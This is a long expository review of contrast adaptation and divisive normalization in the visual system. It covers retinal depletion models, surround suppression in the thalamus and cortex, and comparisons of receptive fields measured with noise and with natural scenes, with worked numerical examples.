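If u stays constant in a version with one inactivated state, the store settles where equal amounts flow through each step. If kᵣ is the rate of recovery, then kₐuR = kᵢA = kᵣI, where I is the inactivated share. Since the three shares add up to 1,

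R = 1 / [1 + u(kₐ/kᵢ + kₐ/kᵣ)]

A higher average u leaves less in the resting state, which lowers the gain. The effect is greatest when inactivation or recovery is slow compared with activation.

An even simpler store, with only resting and active states, shows why the response also becomes faster. Suppose contents become active at a rate of 10u per second and return to rest at 10 per second. After a small pulse of extra input, the response decays with a time constant of 1/(10u + 10) seconds. If a switch to high contrast raises the average u from 0.25 to 1, the store changes as follows:

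| | Average input u | Resting share | Gain | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast, settled | 0.25 | 0.8 | 8 | 80 ms |
| Immediately after the switch | 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 50 ms |
| High contrast, settled | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 ms |

The response speeds up at once because the time constant depends on the current input, but the gain falls only as the store is depleted. Ozuysal and Baccus found the same order in their full model, where the gain lagged behind the change in timing by up to twice the length of the cell's filter.

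The full model for ganglion cells has two inactivated states. Contents pass quickly through the first but enter and leave the second slowly. After a switch to high contrast, the share in the active state rises quickly, which raises the baseline voltage. The slow state then gradually fills from the others, and the baseline falls again. Ozuysal and Baccus had to let recovery from the slow state speed up as u increases to make adaptation slower after a drop in contrast.

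The model was fitted to voltage recordings from salamander retinas, made while the stimulus contrast changed every 20 seconds. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the recorded voltage, compared with 0.90 between responses to repeats of the same stimulus. A standard LN analysis of the model's output showed the same fast changes in filter and gain, and the same slow drift in baseline, as in the cells.

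Ozuysal and Baccus then changed the statistics of u inside the model. When they kept its mean constant across contrasts, the gain no longer fell as contrast rose. When they let only the mean vary, the gain fell more than usual. The store therefore responds to the mean of a rectified signal, which rises with contrast, without a separate measurement of variance.

Several of the fitted values resemble measurements of vesicles in bipolar cells. In the pathway that responds to brightening, the slow state held 99.1% of the store, and earlier work had estimated that 99.3% of vesicles were in a reserve pool. The fitted rate of fast recovery, 1.4 per second, was close to a measured refilling rate of 1.3, but its uncertainty of 1.8 makes it weak evidence. For adaptation within bipolar cells, the fitted recovery was too fast to match vesicle depletion in the photoreceptors that give them input.

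The model's rules and constants stay the same, but its slow changes are more than apparent adaptation. The resting share of the store depends on stimulation from many seconds earlier, and it alters the response to the same later flash. A cell can therefore have a changing internal state even if one set of parameters works for every ensemble, so the researcher also has to check whether the model contains such a slow variable.

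In *Adaptive feature detection from differential processing in parallel retinal pathways*, Ozuysal, Kastner and Baccus (2018) revised part of the explanation. They studied cells that receive input from both an On pathway, which responds to brightening, and an Off pathway, which responds to dimming. At high contrast these cells become less sensitive to steady light and more sensitive to changes. Blocking the On pathway with a drug reduced this shift in preferred frequency from 5.7 to 0.7 Hz per unit of contrast, but had little effect on the changes in gain, delay and baseline. In spike recordings from ganglion cells, some of which had no On input, the drug reduced the shift by less than half.

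The model suggests that this shift comes mostly from a difference in threshold. The On pathway has a higher threshold, so it contributes little at low contrast and much more at high contrast. When the researchers swapped the two pathways' threshold curves in the model, the pathways' adaptive behaviour swapped too. Swapping the stores had much less effect. This part of the filter's change in shape therefore comes from a change in how much each pathway contributes, while each pathway's initial filter stays constant. Liu and Gollisch had reached a similar description from spikes alone.

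Depletion may not explain fast adaptation in every cell type. *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes the input to one type of mouse ganglion cell as excitation divided by a delayed suppressive signal. The model does not include slow adaptation. Ozuysal and colleagues suggest that cells with more linear responses may need this kind of division, because a depletion mechanism works best after a sharp threshold.

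### Adaptation to correlations between pixels

Smirnakis and colleagues found that ganglion cells adapt to spatial correlations as well as to contrast. *Dynamic Predictive Coding by the Retina* (Hosoya, Baccus and Meister, 2005) showed that the receptive field can change after a few seconds in an environment with new correlations. The retina was exposed to different environments, such as uniform flicker and a flickering checkerboard, and the receptive field was measured after each one with the same kind of probe stimulus. Using the same probe avoids much of the bias of comparing filters measured with different stimulus ensembles. A cell whose properties stay fixed and whose memory is short should also give the same filter after each environment, once the probe has lasted longer than that memory.

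The changes made the cells less sensitive to patterns that were predictable in the recent environment. Hosoya and colleagues explained this with a network of amacrine cells whose inhibitory synapses strengthen when the amacrine cell and its target are active together, and weaken when their activity is opposed.

In a simple version, a ganglion cell's output is c − wn, where c is the central pixel, n is a neighbouring pixel, and w is the strength of inhibition. If both pixels have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the learning rule increases w to 0.8, where the output is uncorrelated with the neighbour and its variance has fallen from 1 to 0.36. If the correlation then drops to zero, the old inhibition only adds noise, and the variance rises to 1.64. As the synapse relearns, w returns to 0 and the variance to 1, so the measured weights on c and n change from (1, −0.8) to (1, 0).

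A similar change can occur without any learning of correlations. Suppose a ganglion cell sums two pathways, with weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) on a pixel and its neighbour, giving a total of (2, 0). When the pixels tend to brighten together, the first pathway is much more active. If depletion halves its gain, the total becomes (1.5, −0.5), and an inhibitory region appears at the neighbour. Ozuysal and Baccus suggest extending their model to several pathways that adapt independently.

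The learning model also leaves out gain control. *On the potential role of lateral connectivity in retinal anticipation* notes that Hosoya and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes a linear network, and that adding gain control makes the analysis much more complex. *A Retinal Circuit Generating a Dynamic Predictive Code for Oriented Features* describes another predictive coding circuit, for features such as lines and edges.

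Changing the contrast while keeping the correlations the same could help distinguish learning from depletion. In the simple learning model, w settles at the correlation between the pixels, so contrast should not affect the final shape of the receptive field. With depletion, higher contrast would weaken the more active pathway further relative to the other, and the inhibitory region should become stronger compared with the centre.

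## Fitting a divisive normalization model that holds across stimulus sets

Depletion and learning take seconds to change a cell, but much of the shift in gain and timing appears within a fraction of a second. Division by the activity of neighbouring cells could explain these fast changes, provided that the same equation and parameters fit the responses to every stimulus set.

### The equation

In its simplest form, divisive normalization is

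R = E / (σ + N)

where R is the cell's response. E is the driving input, usually the output of the cell's filter with negative values set to zero. N is the pooled activity of many cells, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The constant σ sets how active the pool has to be before the division matters. When N is much smaller than σ, the response is close to E/σ and the cell behaves like an LN cell. When N is much larger, the response is close to E/N and depends on how strongly the stimulus drives this cell compared with its neighbours. Multiplying E, σ and N by the same number does not change R, so σ can be set to 1.

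The model must also specify the pool's region and time window. The region is usually wider than the area that drives the cell, and the pooled cells have a range of preferences, so a stimulus can raise N without raising E. The window determines how quickly the divisor follows a change in the stimulus. If the window is 100 milliseconds long, the divisor catches up with a new contrast 100 milliseconds after the switch.

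A longer normalization window makes fast gain control harder to tell from slow adaptation. *Perceptual Support for Temporal Normalization Across Hundreds of Milliseconds* (2025) argues for a long window in human vision. In temporal crowding, for example, distractors shown before and after a target make it harder to see, even when the images start 475 milliseconds apart. This evidence concerns perception, and the window for a single cell in early vision could be much shorter.

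### How a fixed divisor changes the measured filter

If the divisor, σ + N, varies independently of the patterns that drive the cell, regression recovers the cell's filter with every weight multiplied by the average of 1/(σ + N). Higher contrast makes the normalization pool more active, which raises N, so the estimated filter shrinks but keeps its shape.

The measured receptive field changes shape when the divisor varies with one of the patterns in the stimulus. For example, suppose a cell's drive is a + b, where a and b are the amounts of a coarse and a fine pattern. Each amount is randomly positive or negative, and a negative response means the cell fires below its average rate. The normalization pool responds only to the coarse pattern, so the cell's response is (a + b)/(1 + |a|). In both stimulus ensembles below, a has a variance of 25.

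| Values of a | Divisor | Fitted weight on a | Fitted weight on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or −5 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1, −1, 7 or −7, equally often | 2 or 8 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

In the second ensemble, the weight on b is the average of 1/2 and 1/8. The weight on a is lower because large values of a influence the regression most, and they always occur with the large divisor. The cell seems to rely more than twice as much on fine detail as on coarse detail, although its equation and the power in each pattern have not changed. This kind of shift can therefore occur even between ensembles matched in contrast and spectrum.

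### A receptive field that shrinks at high contrast

Under the same equation, the apparent size of a receptive field can change with contrast. Suppose that at full contrast, small, medium and large patches of stripes give a cell a drive E of 10, 16 and 18, and that the normalization pool's activity N is 1, 3 and 8. Drive and pool activity are both proportional to contrast c, so the cell's response is R = cE/(1 + cN).

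| Contrast | Small patch | Medium patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.196 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The cell prefers the large patch at the lowest contrast, the medium one at a contrast of 0.1 and the small one at full contrast. At low contrast the divisor is close to 1 for every patch, so the cell responds most to the patch that provides the most drive. At high contrast the pool dominates the divisor, and the large patch activates the pool far more than it adds to the drive. The regions that supply E and N are the same throughout, but an experimenter who measured only the preferred size would conclude that the receptive field had shrunk.

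Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized macaques and measured the smallest patch of drifting stripes that gave at least 95% of a cell's maximum response. In 79 cells, this patch was on average about 2.5 times as wide at 6% contrast as at high contrast. Other researchers had suggested that connections between cortical cells become more effective at low contrast and enlarge the region that excites the cell.

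To test whether the region had to grow, Cavanaugh and colleagues fitted

R(x) = k_c L_c(x) / [1 + k_s L_s(x)]

where x is the diameter of the patch. L_c and L_s grow as the patch covers more of two bell-shaped regions, a centre that excites the cell and a wider surround that suppresses it. The gains of the two regions are k_c and k_s. One version of the model let only the centre's gain change with contrast, and its average error was 0.99 after allowing for the number of parameters. Letting both gains change reduced the error to 0.86. When the centre's width could change as well, the error rose to 1.14, so the extra parameter did not earn its place.

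This is good evidence that the regions can stay the same size. It does not show that one equation holds at every contrast, because the researchers fitted new gains for each contrast. In the worked example, however, the same numbers for E and N produce all three rows of the table.

The case for division over subtraction is weaker. Cavanaugh and colleagues varied the contrast of the centre and surround separately in 66 cells and compared three models. The average error was 2.38 for a model that subtracts the surround's signal, 2.24 for one in which the surround makes the cell need more contrast to respond, and 2.15 for one in which the surround scales down every response by the same factor. Subtraction fit best in fewer than a quarter of the cells, but the average errors are close.

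The winning model also does not quite match the simplest equation. If a surround stimulus adds a fixed amount S to the divisor, the response to a centre stimulus of contrast c is cE/(1 + S + cN). As c increases, cN becomes much larger than S, so the surround should have less and less effect. A surround that scales every response by the same factor must therefore do more than add to the divisor. A model that allowed both effects had an average error of 1.82.

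The surround's strength also changed while the stimulus stayed the same. Cavanaugh and colleagues divided the responses of 208 cells into 0.64-second slices and found that the preferred patch grew to about 1.8 times its initial width within roughly 3 seconds. A model with fixed regions again fitted well, but the surround's gain had to fall almost to zero over about 4 seconds. A fixed equation with a short time window cannot produce this drift, because the patch and its contrast did not change. The receptive field therefore seems to expand partly because low contrast drives a fixed divisor only weakly, and partly because prolonged stimulation weakens the divisor itself, which is adaptation in the strict sense.

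### Masks that do not drive the cell

A fixed output curve that flattens out can also lower the fitted gain at high contrast, even without a normalization pool. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon tested this alternative in *Linearity and normalization in simple cells of the macaque primary visual cortex* (1997). They showed macaques single gratings (patterns of stripes), pairs of overlaid gratings, and gratings covered by flickering noise. The normalization model accounted for the responses much better than the flattening curve.

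A curve that depends only on the drive cannot explain masking. Suppose a grating gives a drive of 10 and pooled activity of 1, so the cell's response is 10/(1 + 1) = 5. A second grating, the mask, lies at right angles to the first and gives no drive and pooled activity of 3. The mask produces no response on its own, but when the two gratings overlap, the response falls to 10/(1 + 1 + 3) = 2. The drive is 10 with or without the mask, so a curve that depends only on the drive would give the same response in both cases, whatever its shape. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon also observed that responses come earlier at high contrast, which an instantaneous curve cannot produce.

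Masks also let researchers measure the pool separately from the drive. Bonin, Mante and Carandini (2005), in *The Suppressive Field of Neurons in Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, did this in 34 cells in the cat's thalamus. They overlaid a test grating and a mask that drifted at different rates, typically about 7 and 13 cycles per second. The response at the test's drift rate came from the test, so any drop in it when the mask appeared showed how strongly the mask activated the divisor.

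Their model is

R = L / (c₅₀ + c_local)

where L is the output of an ordinary receptive field with a centre and surround, and c₅₀ is a constant. The divisor contains c_local, the standard deviation of the light intensity over a region they call the suppressive field, after a bank of filters has processed the image. They varied the mask's contrast to find c₅₀, its diameter to find the size of the suppressive field, and its stripe width to find which patterns the filters pass.

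They then fixed these values and predicted responses to single gratings of many sizes and contrasts, which they had not used to fit the divisor. The predictions explained 91.1% of the variance in the median cell. They still fitted an overall scale factor in each experiment to allow for drifts in responsiveness over recordings that lasted hours, but this factor cannot change which size a cell prefers.

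| | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred diameter at 10% contrast | 3.8° | 4.1° |
| Preferred diameter at 100% contrast | 2.4° | 2.5° |
| Drop in response from best to largest patch, 10% contrast | 27% | 11% |
| Drop in response from best to largest patch, 100% contrast | 39% | 37% |

The main miss is at low contrast, where large patches suppressed real cells more than the model allows.

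The model also made the new prediction that responses should level off with contrast mainly for large stimuli. In the worked example, a 50-fold rise in contrast increases the response to the small patch about 25-fold, but the response to the large one only about 6-fold. Bonin and colleagues described the growth of each cell's response with contrast as a power law, where an exponent of 1 means proportional growth. The exponent averaged 0.78 for the smallest effective patches and 0.46 for the largest. Saturation in these cells therefore comes mostly from the pool, and little of it from a ceiling on the cell's own output.

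### From gratings to natural films

Because Bonin and colleagues modelled only the size of the response, their equation applies to one rate of flicker at a time. *Functional mechanisms shaping lateral geniculate responses to artificial and natural stimuli* extends it to any sequence of images. The model starts with a fixed filter and passes its output through two leaky stages, one for light level and one for contrast. A leaky stage follows

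C dr/dt = s − g r

where s is its input, r is its output, C is a constant and g is the leak. With a steady input, the output settles at s/g with a time constant of C/g. A larger leak therefore lowers the gain and speeds up the response together.

The effect is strongest for slow changes. If the time constant is 50 milliseconds, doubling the leak halves the response to steady input but lowers the response to 20 Hz flicker by less than 4%. Kim and Rieke found this pattern in retinal filters at high contrast. *Contrast normalization affects response time-course of visual interneurons* (2023) supports a similar account in the fruit fly, where a moving surround made several types of cell respond faster. Response saturation could not explain the change in timing.

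In the thalamic model, the leak for contrast grows as contrast to the power 0.68, so a tenfold increase in contrast cuts the gain for slow stimuli to about a fifth. The pool consists of 169 model cells with the same properties as the recorded cell but slightly different positions around it. The pool's region is about twice as wide as the receptive field's centre, measured by the diameter that holds half its weight. The signal for light level extends over about 100 milliseconds. The signal for contrast comes from the pooled cells' responses, with no further averaging over time.

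The researchers fitted the model to responses to drifting gratings. It explained about 80% of the stimulus-driven variance, which is the variance left after removing random differences between repeats. They then kept nearly all the parameters fixed and tested the model on the cats' responses to natural films, including one from a camera on a cat's head and clips from a Disney cartoon. The model explained 59% of the stimulus-driven variance in the median cell. In one example cell it explained 65%, while the best single filter without a divisor could explain at most 54%.

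When the researchers searched for the best combination of light level and contrast for each film, the resulting filters explained 57% of the variance, no more than with the model's own gain settings. The unexplained variance must therefore come mostly from something other than poor gain settings. The model explained a similar share, 61%, for rapid sequences of flashed gratings, so its errors on films seem to have more to do with rapid change than with natural content.

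The model's predictions were too smooth at fine timescales. They were also worse on trials in which the cells fired more spikes in bursts, explaining 54% of the variance compared with 60% on trials with fewer bursts. The researchers expect a better description of spike generation to help. The division itself may also be inadequate. For films, the model only partly corrected the errors of a fixed filter, perhaps because contrast affects the centre and surround differently.

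When the researchers replaced the first 6 seconds of a film with a blank screen, responses to the next 2 seconds were indistinguishable from those recorded with the original film, so slow adaptation was not the cause. However, 6 seconds of film is a weak adapting stimulus compared with the 30 seconds or more of high-contrast stripes that Solomon and colleagues used to adapt cells in the macaque thalamus.

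### Divisors that depend on history

If a model with fixed normalization weights doesn't fit across stimulus sets, the researcher can let the weights change with experience. *Visual adaptation as inhibitory reweighting* (Westrick, Heeger and Landy, 2016) describes a model in which cells that are active together come to suppress each other more, while each cell's driving input stays the same.

In the model, adaptation can shift a cell's preferred stimulus. Suppose a cell's drive is 8, 10 and 8 for stripes tilted at −20°, 0° and 20°. If the divisor is 2 for all three, the responses are 4, 5 and 4. After long exposure to stripes at 20°, the cells that respond to those stripes have a larger weight in the normalization pool. These cells are silent at −20°, somewhat active at 0° and most active at 20°, so the divisors might become 2, 2.6 and 4. The responses are then 4, 3.8 and 2, and the cell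 prefers −20°. Tuning curves in the visual cortex do shift away from a pattern after long exposure to it. A loss of gain in the cell alone would scale all three responses equally and leave the preference at 0°.

The rule also predicts that stimulus timing matters. Aschner, Solomon and colleagues, in *Temporal contingencies determine whether adaptation strengthens or weakens normalization*, exposed macaques to two gratings at right angles. The gratings later masked each other more strongly if they had appeared together, and less strongly if they had alternated. Fatigue in individual cells does not easily explain this difference, since both treatments used the same gratings.

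*Temporal dynamics of normalization reweighting* (2023) reports that, in human EEG and MEG recordings, suppression between stimuli grows over the first 2 to 5 seconds. The burst of activity when a stimulus first appears may account for part of that growth.

A network can also include an adaptation stage taken from known biology. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks* (Idrees, Manookin and colleagues, 2024) uses a stage that models how photoreceptors turn light into current. A messenger molecule keeps a photoreceptor's channels open, and light speeds up the molecule's breakdown. In simplified form, if the cell makes the messenger at a rate M and breaks it down at a rate P for each unit present, the amount settles at M/P with a time constant of 1/P. Brighter light raises P, so the stage divides by a larger number and responds faster, as the leaky stage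 in the thalamic model does.

Idrees and colleagues placed this stage in front of a convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every point of an image. They trained the combined model on the responses of 57 primate parasol ganglion cells to 36 minutes of noise and then 8 minutes of natural film, and tested it on a film not used in training. It explained 81% of the explainable variance, compared with 68% for a conventional network, although the test film lasted only 6 seconds. *Author Correction* (Idrees, Manookin and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures in place of the original 49% and 38%, because the first analysis had flipped the films' movement from left to right.

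Two controls suggest that the gain comes from adaptation. A front end with a fixed linear filter reached 73%, not significantly different from the conventional network's result. The full stage, with parameters fixed at values measured in rod photoreceptors, reached 75%. When the parameters were trained, part of the improvement may have come from the stage modeling processing that happens elsewhere in the retina.

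The conventional network already had some gain control, since it standardized its input over each 640-millisecond stretch of film, much as normalization layers rescale activity inside language models. This removes differences in overall light level, but apparently does not replace a divisor that follows the light at each point from moment to moment. Idrees and colleagues also trained networks at two light levels and tested them on a third, and those with the photoreceptor stage generalized better.

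### Circuits that could divide

The equation does not specify how a circuit carries out the division. Carandini and Heeger (1994), in *Summation and Division by Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex*, proposed that the cell membrane does it. The membrane sums the currents that reach it, and its voltage is that sum divided by the total conductance, a measure of how easily current leaks out. Pooled activity could therefore divide the voltage by opening channels that add conductance but little current.

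The membrane account works for voltage but is harder to reconcile with spiking. According to *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* (2026), extra conductance alone subtracts from the firing rate rather than dividing it. Recordings also show that adding a stimulus the cell does not prefer reduces both the excitation and the inhibition that reach it, whereas under the membrane account inhibition should increase.

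A circuit that amplifies its own activity could reduce both. If cells with drive E feed a fraction a of their response R back to themselves, then R = E + aR, so R = E/(1 − a). The response is 10 times the drive when a = 0.9 but only twice the drive when a = 0.5. Pooled activity can therefore divide the response by reducing the feedback. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* (2025) develops a model of this kind in which inhibitory cells control the amplification. With constant input, its activity settles at exactly the value the normalization equation gives.

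However, feedback within the cortex may not be necessary. The 2026 circuit model paper cites recent experiments in which signals from earlier stages were enough to explain weak responses to combined stimuli in the primary visual cortex. So several circuits can settle at the same response, and a good fit to average firing rates will not distinguish them.

The properties of the pool can help narrow down where the divisor comes from. In the cat's thalamus, Bonin and colleagues found that the suppressive field had no preferred orientation and responded strongly to rapid flicker and very coarse patterns, which barely excite cortical cells. These properties fit a divisor inherited from the retina, perhaps combined with inhibition in the thalamus, and make feedback from the cortex an unlikely source.

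The cortex seems to add its own divisor, which pools over a wider region. Cavanaugh and colleagues converted the surrounds of macaque cells into distances across the cortical surface and found that more than half exceeded 7 millimetres, close to the limit of direct connections within the area. They suggested that feedback from higher areas supplies the part of the surround that direct connections can't reach. Nassi, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues (2014), in *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*, tested that idea in alert macaques by comparing responses with and without feedback from two higher areas, V2 and V3. They found that the feedback widened the normalization pool.

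### Whether a flexible divisor could ever fail

With no limits on the pool, the normalization equation can fit almost any data. For a known drive E and a measured response R, setting N = E/R − 1 gives a perfect fit as long as R is no larger than E. The full-contrast responses of 5, 4 and 2 in the size example require pooled activity of 1, 3 and 8. Pooled activity of 1 for every patch would have fitted responses of 5, 8 and 9 equally well, even though they show no preference for small patches. A size-tuning curve at one contrast therefore does not test the model.

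Responses at a second contrast can test the model. Once the full-contrast data have fixed N at 1, 3 and 8, the equation predicts responses of 0.196, 0.302 and 0.310 at a contrast of 0.02 without further adjustment, so the cell no longer prefers the small patch. A model that subtracts the surround could also produce the full-contrast responses of 5, 4 and 2, by subtracting 5, 12 and 16 from the drive. If drive and subtraction both scale with contrast, this model gives 0.1, 0.08 and 0.04 at a contrast of 0.02, and the cell still prefers the small patch.

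The constant σ also needs to be constrained. Cells often shift their sensitivity to suit the surrounding contrast, and a modeller can reproduce this by changing σ. *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* (2013) points out that this produces a range of divisive mechanisms, one for each value of σ, with more freedom to fit the data. Giving every ensemble its own σ can match any change in overall gain, but it describes adaptation without explaining it.

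Fixed versions of the divisive normalization model have failed to hold across stimulus sets. Fang, Bloem and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, measured brain activity while people looked at straight parallel lines and at curved ones. The classical model, whose normalization pool includes all orientations, could not explain the relative size of the two responses. A model that gives more weight to surrounding cells with the same preferred orientation as the cell being normalized does better, because straight parallel lines activate many such cells and curved lines activate fewer.

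*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021) reached a similar conclusion without assuming it. A network learned both the filters and the weights of the normalization pool from single-cell responses to natural images, and the pool again favoured certain orientations. Because two such different methods agree, the tuning is less likely to be an artifact of the model's flexibility. But the network learned its weights from one broad class of images, and good predictions for new images of that class would not show that the same weights hold for noise or gratings.

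It is therefore safest to follow the order used in the thalamus work, which is to measure the normalization pool with masks and fix its region, window and weights before predicting responses to any new stimulus ensemble.

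## Comparing noise with natural scenes

White noise and natural scenes differ in their power spectra, in higher-order structure such as edges, and in how much contrast varies from place to place. Any of these differences could shift a cell's filter. The power spectrum is the easiest to reason about, because the efficient coding hypothesis predicts exactly how the filter should change with it.

### The prediction for Gaussian stimuli

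An ensemble's amplitude spectrum P(k) is the square root of its power at each spatial frequency k. If a filter has sensitivity L(k) to that frequency, the frequency's contribution to the output has a typical size of L(k)P(k). In Gaussian stimuli, different frequencies vary independently, so these products determine all the statistics of the filter's output.

Sharpee and colleagues use this to predict how an efficient cell should change. Suppose that the filter L_A, together with some output curve, is the best choice for Gaussian ensemble A, and that the stimuli then switch to Gaussian ensemble B. The cell can keep its curve and adopt a new filter for which

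L_A(k) P_A(k) = L_B(k) P_B(k)

at every frequency. The new filter's output then has the same statistics as the old one's, and so do the cell's spikes. No other filter and curve can do better with B. If they did, the equation would convert them into a filter and curve for A that outperformed the best choice for A, which is impossible.

If only the contrast doubles, P doubles at every frequency and L should halve, the rescaling Brenner and colleagues found in H1. If the spectrum changes, the filter's shape should change too. Power in natural scenes falls roughly as 1/k², so amplitude falls roughly as 1/k, and a fine pattern with seven times the frequency of a coarse one has about one-seventh its amplitude.

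| | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude in noise | 5 | 5 |
| Amplitude in natural scenes | 7 | 1 |
| Filter used with noise | 1 | 1 |
| Output if the same filter is used with scenes | 7 | 1 |
| Predicted filter for scenes | 0.71 | 5 |
| Output of the predicted filter | 5 | 5 |

The noise and the natural scenes both have a total power of 50, so their overall contrast is the same. An unchanged filter would give outputs of the same size for both, but the coarse pattern would supply 98% of the output variance for scenes, compared with half for noise. To restore equal contributions, the cell should become 29% less sensitive to the coarse pattern and five times as sensitive to the fine one.

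In this example the predicted outputs are equal across frequencies, a special case called whitening. Older theories based on linear cells predict whitening for every ensemble, at least at low frequencies. Sharpee and colleagues' equation requires only that the products stay the same across ensembles.

The argument has two weak points. Natural scenes are not Gaussian, and the equation ignores noise that enters before the filter. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* that the random arrival of photons adds about the same amount of noise at every frequency, whereas the signal in natural scenes weakens towards high frequencies. If photon noise has an amplitude of 1 in the example, the fine pattern in scenes is no stronger than the noise, and a fivefold increase in sensitivity amplifies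 both. The best filter might then suppress fine detail instead of amplifying it.

Efficient coding predicts lower sensitivity to coarse detail with natural scenes, but its prediction for fine detail depends on the noise. Without a measurement of that noise, either an increase or a decrease in sensitivity to fine detail could be consistent with efficient coding.

### Simple cells in the cat's visual cortex

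Theunissen and colleagues reported in 2000 and 2001 that filters measured with natural stimuli differ from filters measured with artificial ones. David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) found the same when they compared natural stimuli with sequences of gratings. These studies used linear models, and each filter best predicted responses to new examples of the ensemble used to measure it. Sharpee and colleagues took this as evidence that the differences were at least partly genuine. But a fixed nonlinear cell would give the same result, as the earlier two-pixel cell with a false inhibitory region did, because regression finds the best linear prediction for whichever ensemble it is fitted to. The finding makes measurement noise an unlikely cause of the differences but does not rule out any of the four explanations.

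Sharpee and colleagues removed much of the bias by searching for the most informative filter. They recorded from 40 simple cells in anaesthetized cats. A typical recording alternated three noise sequences with three films, each lasting 546 seconds. To make the cells fire more, the researchers limited each frame of noise to one of eight spatial frequency bands, chosen at random. The noise was white overall, but its power at any one frequency came in bursts, so it was not strictly Gaussian either.

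Removing the bias brought the film filter closer to the noise filter in all 40 cells, and the remaining difference partly matched the prediction. For static patterns, the film had more power than the noise at low spatial frequencies, and the cells were less sensitive to those frequencies during the film. For patterns that changed at 10 Hz, the noise had more power at nearly all spatial frequencies, and the cells were less sensitive to low spatial frequencies during the noise. A general loss of sensitivity to low spatial frequencies during films would not easily explain this reversal.

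At middle and high spatial frequencies, however, sensitivity did not change. In the two-pattern example, the filter for scenes would be (0.71, 1) instead of the predicted (0.71, 5). Sharpee and colleagues say they can only speculate about what limits the frequency range of the change, and noise before the filter is one possibility. The products L(k)P(k) also varied with frequency in both ensembles, so the cells did not whiten their input.

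Sharpee and colleagues then applied each filter to both ensembles and calculated how much information its output carried about the spikes, using data held out from the fitting. The two filters were about equally informative when each was applied to the ensemble it was fitted to. Swapping the filters reduced the information substantially. The same analysis of a simulated LN cell with a fixed filter did not show this effect.

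The test rules out overfitting and shows that the differences between the filters matter for the neural code, but it is much weaker evidence of adaptation. The search selects the most informative filter for one ensemble, so whenever the best filters for two ensembles differ, each should be less informative for the other ensemble. A cell with several filters would show this result even if it did not adapt, and these cells appear to have several.

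Sharpee and colleagues warn that a static code could produce such results, so they also looked for change over time. Estimating a filter required about 5 minutes of data, but measuring the information carried by a fixed filter required only about 30 seconds, so they tracked that information instead. They estimated the fixed filter from the second half of the films, when the cells should have been well adapted, and applied it to successive 34-second periods of the first half.

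If a cell follows fixed rules and has a short memory, this information should stay constant. Averaged over 45 cells, it rose with a time constant of 42 seconds. When the researchers applied the same filter to the noise recordings, the information fell with a time constant of 22 minutes. Most individual cells showed no significant trend, probably because the estimates from such short periods were noisy.

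Nearby parts of a film can be more alike than distant ones, which might make a filter from the second half seem to improve as the first half goes on. To check, the researchers applied a filter from the middle of the films to the first and last quarters. The information still rose at the start, with a time constant of 55 seconds, and did not fall at the end. This problem does not affect the fall in information during noise, because the noise had the same statistics throughout.

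The 22-minute time constant is less certain because it is an extrapolation. Each noise sequence lasted about 9 minutes, by which time such a process would be only a third complete, so the measured noise filters probably describe cells that were still adapting. The information carried by the noise filter showed no significant trend in either ensemble.

A slow change in threshold could also alter the information without changing the filter. Noise filters estimated from later parts of the recordings were less like the film filters, which is some direct evidence that the filter itself changed, but this trend was weak.

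Bias and short-memory rules, including a fast divisor, cannot account for the slow drift. They could still account for much of the difference between the filters, because the experiment does not show how much of that difference was present immediately after each switch. In a given cell, fixed rules might cause a large, immediate shift in the filter, and adaptation a small, slow one.

### Varying contrast and correlations separately

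The cortex may also inherit part of the shift from earlier stages. Sharpee and colleagues argued for a cortical origin, partly because earlier work in the thalamus had found no change in most cells' temporal filtering between noise and natural stimuli. A year later, in *Adaptation to Stimulus Contrast and Correlations during Natural Visual Stimulation*, Lesica, Jin and colleagues (2007) found changes in both spatial and temporal filtering in the thalamus.

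Researchers showed anaesthetized cats a film from a camera mounted on a cat's head, and black-and-white noise, each at high and low contrast. They measured the effect of contrast by comparing responses to the high- and low-contrast versions of the same stimulus. They measured the effect of correlations by comparing responses to the low-contrast film and the low-contrast noise, because the cells fired at similar rates to both. They had responses to all four stimuli for 31 cells, and to both versions of the film for 68.

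| Change in stimulus | Width of centre | Surround relative to centre | Duration of response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, high to low contrast | No significant change | −17% | +16% | +89% |
| Noise, high to low contrast | No significant change | −18% | +15% | +148% |
| Film to noise, both at low contrast | −20% | −34% | +15% | +296% |

Removing correlations thus had some of the same effects as lowering contrast, but only correlations affected the width of the centre. Compared with noise, film gave cells a stronger surround, which reduces sensitivity to coarse detail, and a wider centre, which reduces sensitivity to fine detail. The stronger surround fits the equation of Sharpee and colleagues, but the wider centre contradicts it and fits the argument from photon noise.

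Two stimuli with similar overall contrast can drive a cell very differently. The noise squares were 0.2 degrees wide and the centres of the receptive fields were typically 0.5 to 0.7 degrees wide, so each centre averaged over several independent squares, whose light and dark values largely cancelled. Neighbouring points in the film tended to brighten together, so they cancelled less. The effective contrast, which Lesica and colleagues define as the standard deviation of the filter's output, was therefore higher for the film.

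The apparent effect of correlations might therefore have been another effect of contrast. To test this, Lesica and colleagues compared the low-contrast film with the high-contrast noise, which had similar effective contrast. The differences in centre width, surround strength and gain remained significant, so they cannot be explained by a mechanism that depends only on how strongly the stimulus drives the cell's own filter.

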